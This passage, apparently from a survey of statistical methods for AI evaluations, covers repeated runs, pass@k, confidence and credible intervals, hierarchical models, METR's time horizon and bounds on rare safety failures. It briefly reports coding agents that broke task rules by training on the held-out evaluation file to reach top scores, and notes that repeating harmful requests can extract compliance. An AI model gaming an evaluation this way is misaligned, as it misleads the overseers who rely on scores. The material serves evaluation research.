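pass@k = 1 − (1 − x)^k

pass^k = x^k

The evaluator doesn't know x, but can estimate both measures from m repeats of which c succeeded, provided m is at least k:

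pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. One formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs from the m that contain at least one success, and the other gives the share that contain only successes. For a whole test, the evaluator averages the results over tasks.

With 3 finishes in 10 runs on The Last Ones, 21 of the 252 possible groups of five runs contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. No group contains only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is zero. The uncertainty in the original count carries over to both estimates. If the true completion rate is anywhere from 7% to 65%, the true pass@5 is anywhere from about 30% to over 99% (calculated).

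For a dangerous capability, pass@k is usually the measure that matters. An attacker who can try five times needs only one success, so an average success rate of 30% badly understates the attacker's chances. The right k is the number of attempts the attacker could really make, which may be small if a failed attempt alerts the defenders. For dependable safe behaviour, the relevant measure is pass^k, with "success" defined as behaving safely, because a model that refuses a dangerous request four times and complies the fifth time has still complied. The two measures are linked because the probability of refusing all k times is one minus the probability of complying at least once.

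In one of the scaffolds, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt on average. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The difference, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which the five attempts had mixed results. The table also includes Bjarnason and colleagues' strongest agent, as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro on 119 Chinese-chess positions from *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026).

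| Agent | k | One attempt | At least one of k | All k | Mixed results (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, coding | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 37.4% |
| Devstral-2, coding | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chess | 3 | 22.1% | 38.7% | 5.9% | 32.8% |

On the LeetCode problems that Zhou and colleagues used, five runs gave mixed results only about 20% of the time. These agents are less consistent, but their results are still far from a coin toss on every task. On most tasks, DeepSWE-preview got the same result in all five attempts. If it had the same 34.4% chance of solving each task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5% (calculated).

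The measure pass^k comes from tau-bench, the customer-service test. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that on tau-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time in a single attempt but only 25% of the time in all of eight attempts. The gap can be much wider on hard tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems from operations research, reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on each task. Of the 34 hardest, the agent solved 11 at least once but only one all three times.

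The choice of measure can also change which model ranks higher. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models three attempts at each of 36 long engineering tasks, scored from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Kimi K2.6 on the average attempt, 0.50 to 0.46, but Kimi was marginally ahead on the best of three, 0.60 to 0.59. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 and scored 0.53 on the best of three. Someone worried about misuse would care more about the best-of-three score.

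Estimating pass@5 or pass^5 requires repeated runs of the same tasks. However many tasks there are, one run of each can't show whether the agent would solve them again. Miller's variance formula shows that one run per task is most efficient if new tasks are free, but that result applies to estimating an average, not to these measures.

Even with repeats, an evaluation needs a large set of tasks. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* recalculated Gemini's results on random subsets of ten positions, with three attempts at each position, and pass^3 was zero in about half of the subsets.

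### Telling two agents apart

Bjarnason and colleagues also work out how many repeats a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation between sweeps and Δ is the true difference between two agents, each agent needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

sweeps, with the usual 5% false positives and 80% power. For σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, this is 15.7 × 2.25 / 4 ≈ 8.8, so nine sweeps. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the requirement to 36. Each sweep covers all 500 tasks, so nine sweeps mean 4,500 runs per agent and 36 mean 18,000.

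In the same study, the least noisy set-up (σ = 0.7) needs 8 sweeps to detect a 1-point difference, and the noisiest (σ = 1.8) needs 51. At the median noise, detecting a 5-point difference takes two sweeps, and the smallest difference that one sweep per agent can detect is about 6 points (calculated). One sweep is therefore enough to detect a large improvement, if the evaluator already knows roughly how noisy the agents are.

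Rankings are less stable than averages because models ranked next to each other often have nearly equal scores. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems three times each, in two languages and with two styles of prompt. In 10 of 12 cases, the ranking from a single run differed from the three-run ranking in the order of at least one pair of models. They recommend at least two runs, because a second run removed about 83% of these reversals.

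The instability is less serious than it sounds. Eight models form 28 pairs, and a swap in any one pair was enough to count the whole ranking as unstable. Each single-run ranking was compared with a three-run ranking that included the same run. When Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues went from one run to three, none of their findings that one model was significantly better than another changed. The reversals seem to have come from pairs that were too close to rank.

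They also report that three runs reduced the standard error by only about 5%, which is hard to reconcile with their method. They measured only the variation between runs, so three independent runs should cut the standard error by 42% (calculated). The 5% figure is therefore not good evidence against repeats.

Averages have been quite stable in other tests. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that use tools and images, the standard deviations across three complete repeats were 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6, and the two models' ranking did not change. However, results on individual tasks can vary even when the average is stable. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical repeats of a coding evaluation in which the overall quality score varied by less than one point on a scale of 100. Of the 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user, 16 passed a formal check in some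 repeats and failed it in others, but the failures in one repeat roughly offset those in another. An evaluator can ignore this variation if only the overall score matters, but not when judging whether the agent can be trusted with a particular job.

An evaluation with a single long task has no other tasks to average out the noise. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that separating the agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, which is in line with the roughly 40 needed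 to distinguish a 30% completion rate on The Last Ones from a 60% rate.

Ten of their 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on the file reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. An evaluation of only three of these runs, chosen at random, would have included no violations about 91% of the time (calculated).

### Refusals that change

The same problem affects the simplest kind of safety test, sending a harmful request and checking whether the model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 such requests to four small models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending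 on the model.

To see how far one answer can be trusted, Larsen drew samples from the 20 answers by one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with the majority label of all 20:

| Answers sampled | Agreement with the majority of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

When the temperature was held fixed, a single answer matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request for a benchmark and at least ten for a deployment decision, though one may be enough at temperature zero.

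The table compares each sample with the majority of the same 20 answers it was drawn from, which inflates agreement. If a model refused or complied at random with equal probability, a single answer would match the majority of its 20 answers about 59% of the time, not 50% (calculated). At 20 samples, agreement is 100% by definition. The table therefore can't show how many answers would be needed to match what the model does over thousands of conversations.

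A majority is also an odd standard for safety. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, its majority label is "refuse" and a single refusal counts as correct, even though a user who asked 20 times would have got the harmful answer. Ten samples would miss this 5% compliance rate about 60% of the time (calculated). Larsen's figures on persistence are more worrying than the 7.5% disagreement. In about 13% of all model-request pairs, the model complied fully at least once in 20 answers (calculated). For half of those pairs, someone repeating the request could expect to succeed within about two attempts.

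Some of the instability comes from the labels. Even when all five answers were identical, the judge labelled them inconsistently for 9 of 154 requests to one model, though for only 1 of 643 to another. Counting partial help as refusal reduces the average share of requests whose label changes from 24.9% to 11.4%. Many of the unstable cases were requests for copyrighted text, where it's debatable what a safe answer is. Answers to the 15 requests about self-harm were nearly always consistent.

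In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that some models with similar scores in a short safety test had clearly different failure rates in a longer one. The short test used about 90 prompts, with three answers each at temperature zero. The longer test collected more answers to the same prompts at several temperatures. But the longer test used higher temperatures, and "failure" included gibberish as well as harmful answers, so more repeats may not account for the whole difference.

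### When five or ten answers are too few

Many evaluations include questions with no single right answer. People disagree about whether a comment is toxic, for example, so an evaluator may compare a model's ratings with the average human rating. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even 5 to 10 responses per item, from each model and from the human raters, are often not enough to compare two models on such a test.

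Homan and colleagues simulated the comparison because no existing dataset had enough ratings per item. They fitted the spread of the simulated people's ratings to real datasets of toxic and offensive comments. One simulated model drew its ratings from the same distribution as the people, and the other drew from a slightly different one. With a fixed total number of responses, they found that it could be better to have fewer items and as many as 100 responses on each. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 responses per item to detect the difference between the models.

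This seems to contradict Miller, but they use a different kind of score. They average a model's ratings of an item, average the human ratings, and take the absolute distance between the two. With few responses, even a perfect model's average differs from the human average by chance. Because a distance is never negative, these errors don't cancel out over many items. They add about the same amount to both models' scores and largely hide the real difference between them. Collecting more responses per item reduces these errors, but adding more items does not.

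The result depends on that choice of score. When Homan and colleagues instead counted the items on which one model came closer than the other, more items and fewer responses worked better. An evaluator should therefore settle how to calculate the score before deciding how many times to repeat each task. Homan and colleagues' numbers come from simulated ratings rather than from agents, so they don't mean that a pass-or-fail safety test needs 25 repeats.

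### The tasks stay the same

One objection is that these studies all hold their tasks fixed. The σ in Bjarnason and colleagues' formula is the variation between sweeps of the same 500 bugs. Nine sweeps can therefore show that an agent improved by 2 points on those bugs, but not that it would do better on others.

Their figures for DeepSWE-preview, an average of 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between sweeps, imply that about half the variance in a single result comes from run-to-run noise and about half from differences between tasks. The score's standard error as a measure of these 500 tasks is 1.5 points after one sweep and 0.5 after ten. If the score is meant to cover similar tasks in general, the standard error is 2.1 points after one sweep and 1.6 after ten, and no number of sweeps would bring it below 1.5 (calculated). An evaluator who ran ten sweeps and reported a standard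 error of 0.5 for the general claim would understate it by a factor of about three.

The amount of noise may not carry over to other models either. Larsen's models were small, and Bjarnason and colleagues used open-weight models rather than the leading commercial ones. In the mathematics test by Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues, older GPT-4 models changed their answers on about 35% of problems, and the newer Grok-4 on only about 10%. But better models also get harder tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far stronger than DeepSWE-preview, yet its results on the chess positions were still mixed about a third of the time.

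For some safety claims, fixed tasks are enough, such as when a developer has a list of requests that a model must never fulfil. Even then, identical repeats test only one version of the set-up. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the coding tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a gap many times larger than the variation between sweeps. Scores also depend on wording. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models with many versions of the same prompts, which differed in details such as the phrasing of instructions but kept the same meaning. The models' scores often overlapped so much that somebody could have picked a wording to favour one model or another. The paper suggests using enough versions that the average is within one point of its long-run value at least 90% of the time. The number required differed between models and between tests. An evaluator who plans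 to ask each question ten times may do better to ask it in ten different ways, because real users won't all use the wording in the test.

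## The view that small samples need a statistical model

People who hold the third view accept that expensive tests will stay small and try to improve the analysis instead. Ten runs of The Last Ones can use up to a billion tokens, so some evaluators cannot afford the extra tasks or repeats required by the first two views. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at AISI point out in *HiBayES* (2025) that a single task in some agent tests already costs hundreds of dollars in tokens. Bowyer and colleagues cite MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning agents on only 75 competitions, and a set of 510 labelled contracts that cost about $2 million to make.

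The usual formulas need many independent results, but an expensive test has only a few, often in related groups. Under the third view, evaluators should therefore use intervals that work for a handful of runs and a statistical model that accounts for the groups.

### Intervals for a handful of runs

Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs of The Last Ones. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is then zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that the model could never finish. With one or two finishes in ten runs, the interval would extend below zero.

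The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating the standard error from each possible true rate rather than from the observed one. It includes every possible true rate that differs from the observed rate by at most 1.96 of its own standard errors. The exact interval, used earlier for 3 finishes in 10, is another option.

A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates before the evaluator sees any results. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n runs, the updated distribution, or *posterior*, is a standard curve called Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s). The middle 95% of it is a *credible interval*. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior is acceptable.

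| Method | 0 of 10 (calculated) | 3 of 10 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% |
| Exact | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.2% to 28% | 11% to 61% |

(The 0.2% is no evidence that Opus 4.6 sometimes succeeds. This kind of credible interval leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end, so it can never reach zero.)

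Bowyer and colleagues tested such methods on simulated evaluations, where they knew the true rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and simulated 200 tests of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 results. With 100 results, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With 10 results, the figure is about 77% (calculated using the same set-up).

Nearly all of the shortfall at ten results comes from tests in which the model passes everything or nothing. For the other outcomes, the usual interval contains the true rate about 94% of the time (calculated). The usual formula is therefore tolerable for a result of 3 out of 10 but useless for 0 out of 10. If a model misbehaves in 5% of runs, about 60% of ten-run tests will contain no misbehaviour, and the usual interval misses the true rate in all of them (calculated).

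The *bootstrap* redraws the observed results at random, with repetition, many thousands of times and records how much the average varies. This doesn't solve the problem, because if all ten runs fail, every redraw also contains ten failures and the average never varies. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval over the exact interval, which is reliable but wider than necessary.

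For two models, a Bayesian analysis can give the probability that one has the higher rate. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10. With uniform priors, the probability that the newer version has the higher rate is about 90% (calculated). The same 20 runs give a one-sided p-value of 0.18 in Fisher's test, which sounds less decisive. Bowyer and colleagues explain that Fisher's test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors, which in effect assume that the earlier version always finishes and the newer one never does. With those priors, the probability is 82% (calculated).

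The simulations somewhat overstate how well the Bayesian method performs, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees the right coverage on average. With the other distributions that Bowyer and colleagues tried, the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. The case against the usual formula is therefore solid, but for a single count there is little reason to prefer the Bayesian interval to Wilson's.

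The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage with grouped results. In simulated tests with several questions per topic, only a Bayesian analysis that modelled the topics had the right coverage at every sample size. The clustered standard errors that Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few questions.

A posterior can also replace the estimates of pass@k and pass^k, which are unstable when k is close to the number of runs. In *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues recommend reporting the posterior for the success rate instead. For 3 successes in 10 runs, averaging over the posterior gives a pass@5 of 82% rather than 92%, and a pass^5 of about 1% rather than zero (calculated).

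### How a hierarchical model works

Suppose an evaluator runs several AI models on several tasks, with and without a safety instruction, and records whether each run ends in a harmful action. A hierarchical model gives every run a probability p of that outcome and builds it from parts:

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + model effect + task effect + condition effect

The left side is the *log-odds* of p. It is zero when p is 50% and can take any value, so adding the effects never pushes p below 0% or above 100%. If the overall level is zero, a task effect of −1 lowers p from 50% to 27%. Adding a model effect of +2 then raises it to 73%.

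A second level describes how the effects vary. The evaluator assumes that the task effects come from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its width from the data. A wide curve means that tasks differ a lot. The model effects can have their own curve. At the top level, the evaluator sets priors for the overall level and for the widths of the curves.

Software then draws thousands of combinations of values, favouring those that fit both the data and the priors. The range of these draws gives a credible interval for any quantity in the model, such as one task's rate or the effect of the safety instruction.

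With the second level, the estimate for a task with few runs also uses results from the other tasks. Analysing each task separately gives noisy estimates for tasks with few runs, while combining all the runs into one rate ignores the differences between tasks. A hierarchical model falls between these two approaches, which statisticians call *partial pooling*. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends it when some tasks have more runs than others, as happens when an evaluator stops repeating tasks that give consistent results and spends the remaining budget on the others.

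### One task with 3 runs and another with 30

Suppose completion rates across a large set of tasks average 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A simple way to describe them is a Beta(2, 3) curve, which has that average and spread. Using this curve as the prior for each task has the same effect as adding two successes and three failures to its record:

estimate = (successes + 2) / (runs + 5)

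An agent succeeds on two thirds of its runs at both of these tasks:

| | Task with 3 runs | Task with 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 20 |
| Observed rate | 67% | 67% |
| Estimated rate (calculated) | 50% | 63% |
| 95% credible interval (calculated) | 18% to 82% | 46% to 78% |

The estimate for the task with three runs moves more than halfway to the average, because five imaginary runs outweigh three real ones. The estimate for the task with 30 runs barely moves. Analysed on its own with a uniform prior, the task with three runs would have an interval from 19% to 93% (calculated), so data from the other tasks mainly help to rule out very high rates.

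The more tasks differ, the less the model pulls each task's estimate toward the average. If the standard deviation across tasks were 40 points instead of 20, the prior would add the equivalent of only half a run in total, and the estimate for the task with three runs would be 63% (calculated). Tasks differ this much in many agent tests, because agents either always pass or always fail most tasks. In those tests, borrowing information from other tasks barely changes the estimate for any single task.

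This example treats the average and the spread as known. A full hierarchical model also estimates them, which requires a reasonable number of tasks. If an evaluator fitted such a model to AISI's two simulated networks, the estimate of the spread would come mostly from the prior.

Borrowing information from other tasks can also hide the result that matters most in a safety test. Suppose an AI model takes a harmful action in 5% of runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 points between tasks, but does so in all three runs of one task. If a Beta distribution with that average and spread describes the variation between tasks, the estimate for this task is 27% (calculated). That is reasonable if the task resembles the others and the three harmful runs were chance, but far too low if the task contains a trigger that the others lack. The evaluator should read the three transcripts before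 accepting the estimate.

### What AISI and NIST found

Luettgau and colleagues built HiBayES, AISI's software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results, and tried it on GAIA, a test of agents with 165 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They ran o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview about ten times per task, and tested o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. This gave 11,650 results, so the data were sparse for each task but not overall.

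On most tasks, the AI models either passed or failed every attempt. A *binomial* model, which assumes that repeated attempts differ only by chance once the known effects are included, fitted these results poorly. A *beta-binomial* model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution, did better on an estimate of how well each model would predict new data. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

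This result shows that the choice of distribution matters in agent tests, because an analysis that ignores the all-or-nothing pattern will overstate the information in ten repeats. Accounting for the pattern doesn't require a Bayesian analysis.

The other examples in *HiBayES* are less persuasive. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Luettgau and colleagues report that the standard errors are much narrower than the intervals from HiBayES and warn that the standard errors could mislead. However, they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which would be about twice as wide anyway. With thousands of questions, the two methods give almost the same 95% intervals. The usual method gives 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning (calculated), and HiBayES gives 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%.

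A more serious problem is their rule that two AI models are equivalent if the narrower of their credible intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. An AI model that finished 3 of 10 runs has an interval from 11% to 61%, and one that finished 30 of 100 has an interval from 22% to 40% (calculated). The rule would call them equivalent even though the first model's true rate could be twice the second's. Fewer runs widen the interval, which makes a finding of equivalence more likely. A better method is to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter, and to claim equivalence only if the interval for the difference lies within that limit.

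NIST's report AI 800-3, by Keller and colleagues, applies the same kind of statistical model, under the name *generalized linear mixed model*, to a much larger set of results. They tested 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

All the methods gave similar estimates of accuracy on similar questions in general, but their intervals differed in width. On GPQA-Diamond, a simple average had the widest intervals, an average that used repeated runs had narrower ones, and the mixed model had the narrowest. The mixed model is more precise because it makes more assumptions about the data, and NIST claims this advantage only when those assumptions fit.

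The mixed model also estimates how difficult each question is, which can help evaluators find faulty questions. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 AI models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how well the models did. These estimates are possible because 22 AI models answered each question. An institute that tests one new model on a dozen new scenarios would have far less data for estimating difficulty.

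### Resampling in groups

An evaluator can also take groups into account without a prior. A *cluster bootstrap* redraws whole groups, such as a task together with all its runs. A *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the results within each group, which gives wider intervals, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026). *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate ordinary software. Its version redraws the scenarios within each app, then variations in the environment, then the runs.

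A bootstrap only resamples the observed results, so it works poorly when a group has very few of them. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows that a hierarchical model with prior information can stabilize the estimate for a task with few questions. It also warns that this information is hard to express as a prior distribution and that the computation is more difficult.

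A 2026 workshop paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares ordinary confidence intervals, a bootstrap of single items, a cluster bootstrap and the HiBayES models on question-and-answer tests and an agent test. The methods that ignored groups gave biased estimates and could show false differences between AI models. On the agent test, the cluster bootstrap's estimates of the effect of reasoning shifted four times as much as the hierarchical model's when the amount of data changed.

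Stable estimates are useful, but stability isn't accuracy. An analyst who ignored the data and always reported the prior would get perfectly stable estimates.

The hierarchy may improve accuracy only modestly. *HSPR* (2026) describes a method for estimating a software agent's full benchmark score from part of the benchmark. Its average error was 1.66 points with the hierarchy and 1.81 without it. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.30, so there may have been no gain. Choosing each task based on earlier results made a much larger difference, because uniform selection raised the error to 3.09 points.

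### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR faces all of these problems in one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. An AI model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each AI model typically attempts every task eight times. METR then fits a curve to the results:

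success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families so that one family can't dominate. It calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap that resamples families, then tasks, then attempts.

The intervals are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's creators wrote in a post for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Repeating the attempts would hardly narrow the intervals, because most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite. Few of those tasks are long, and none takes a human more than 30 hours.

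The bootstrap redraws the data but always fits the same kind of curve, so its interval doesn't include uncertainty about the choice of curve. METR examined this uncertainty in a March 2026 note, after correcting a mistake. Its software had included a penalty on steep curves, which works like a prior favoring a slow decline in success as tasks get longer. The penalty wasn't meant to affect the results, but removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on those of earlier models.

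The note then tries other assumptions, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, about 12 hours:

| Change | Effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves | up to about 35% lower |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 40% lower, at 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | perhaps 25% to 40% lower, very uncertain |

One of METR's checks shows how much the choice of curve can affect the result. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The few failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, and with few long tasks to constrain it, the shallower curve reached 50% at a longer task length.

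The private-task result depends on even fewer tasks. Most of the drop comes from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Most of these changes left the estimates inside METR's intervals, which were wide enough to cover mistakes that the bootstrap was not designed to capture. (How METR scores the runs matters as well, and it later scored OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways.)

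### Different curves through the same points

An online critique, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a Bayesian model to METR's results for all the AI models together, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time, which fit the existing data about equally well but give different forecasts. With a constant doubling time, the average forecast date for reaching a 50% horizon of 125 years is July 2032. With one accelerating curve it is December 2029, and with a curve that levels off, the forecasts almost never reach that horizon.

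A commenter from METR replied that results going back to 2019 would rule out some of the shapes. The critic added the older results that were available, and the shapes still fitted about equally well. The past trend is better supported, since the critic estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months if growth is exponential, close to METR's own figure.

The critic also argues that METR greatly overstates the 80% horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes four times in five. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and at high success rates the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. For one leading AI model, the critic estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR estimated 42. People working with METR replied that their curve already reflects this variation, because they fit it to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard. The critic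 withdrew the claim that METR measures success only on tasks of typical difficulty, but still doubted that METR's figure captures the variation properly.

A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model of much the same data. His 80% horizons were about twice METR's, while the critique's were below METR's. Many of the longest tasks have only a guessed human time, and he suggested that the two analyses differ because of how they treat those guesses. The critique treats errors in them as real differences in difficulty, whereas he handled the guessed times separately, a choice that few readers would notice.

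### When the prior supplies the answer

The main objection to the third view is that when data are scarce, the answer may come from the assumptions. Ten runs without a success, combined with a uniform prior, give an upper limit of 28% on the success rate. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, the limit falls to 3.3% (calculated). Switching to this prior has the same effect as keeping the uniform prior and adding 98 failed runs to the data. After 1,000 runs without a success, the two priors would give nearly the same limit, 0.37% and 0.34% (calculated).

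A prior can have this effect even when the people who chose it consider it mild. In the HiBayES analysis of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prior allows only a slight difference between the log-odds for coding and reasoning, with a standard deviation of around 0.1. The real gap was about 1.8 (calculated), and the data from thousands of questions easily overrode the prior. If the AI model had instead answered only ten questions in each area, with 5 right in one and 8 in the other, an analysis with the standard deviation fixed at 0.1 would put both success rates at a little over 60%, within about a percentage point of each other (calculated). The evaluator would conclude, mostly because of the prior, that the AI model was equally good at both.

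Luettgau and colleagues reply that a Bayesian analysis states its assumptions openly, so others can criticise them, and that a uniform prior is an assumption too. They also recommend simulating results from the prior before looking at the data. Here the simulated scores for coding and reasoning would usually be within a few points of each other, so an evaluator who expects larger gaps should choose a wider prior.

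The other safeguard is to repeat the analysis with different reasonable assumptions, as METR did. If the conclusion stays the same, it probably doesn't depend on the assumptions. If it changes, the evaluator should report the full range of results, because the data are not enough to decide between them.

METR also tested its curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the real results on the omitted family. The predictions were best when every AI model's curve had the same steepness. This supports the third view, since sharing information between AI models worked better than estimating each one's steepness separately.

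Such a test can't show which curve is right for tasks longer than any in the suite. More elaborate statistical models don't solve this problem, and METR says in its post on the measure's limitations that the suite has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. Measuring a horizon at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than METR has in its whole suite.

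## The view that rare failures matter more than averages

The first three views mostly concern typical rates, whereas the fourth concerns harmful failures so rare that they barely change an average. Suppose one model never explains how to make a nerve agent and another does so in one answer out of 100,000. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the second model would get the same perfect score as the first 99% of the time (calculated).

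Rare failures matter because people use these models so heavily. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. At that volume, a one-in-a-million behaviour would occur about 2,500 times a day (calculated).

One confirmed failure proves that a model can fail in that way, but runs without the failure only put an upper limit on its estimated rate.

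### What clean runs rule out

If a model fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean runs, the evaluator sets this probability to 5% and solves for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate p is roughly 3/n. At any higher rate, n clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) for small p, and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, after a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

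| Clean runs | Highest rate they allow (calculated) | Failures in a million uses at that rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

(The exact interval for 0 of 10 ended at 31% earlier because it was two-sided. Here the whole 5% allowance for error is at the upper end.)

The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a failure at least once with 95% probability, n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. A failure with a 1% rate takes 299 runs, one with a 0.1% rate takes 2,995, and a one-in-a-million failure takes about 3 million. Broadwater points out that the expected number of failures in use is the rate times the number of uses, so a one-in-a-million failure should happen about once in a million uses. This assumes independent uses under fixed conditions, so an attacker who learns from each refusal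 would succeed more often than the formula predicts.

Public test sets are too small for the lower failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compares eight of them. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% rate, but even the largest, with 2,100, is too small for a 0.1% rate. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would show no failures 73% of the time.

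The limit is also weaker if the evaluator watches for many kinds of failure, because each kind is another chance for a fairly common failure to go unseen. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) starts from a simple correction that makes the limit ln(M/0.05)/n for M kinds of failure. With 300 clean runs, the limit rises from 1% for one kind of failure to 2% for 20 kinds (calculated).

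That correction requires a list of the possible failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead puts an upper limit on the combined probability of all failure modes that testing hasn't revealed. Its simulations repeatedly draw 3,000 sessions from 4,961 recorded coding sessions, so the limit can be compared with the true probability of the unseen failures. A combined probability can't distinguish one moderately common failure from hundreds of extremely rare ones, a limitation that Colombi and colleagues note for this kind of measure.

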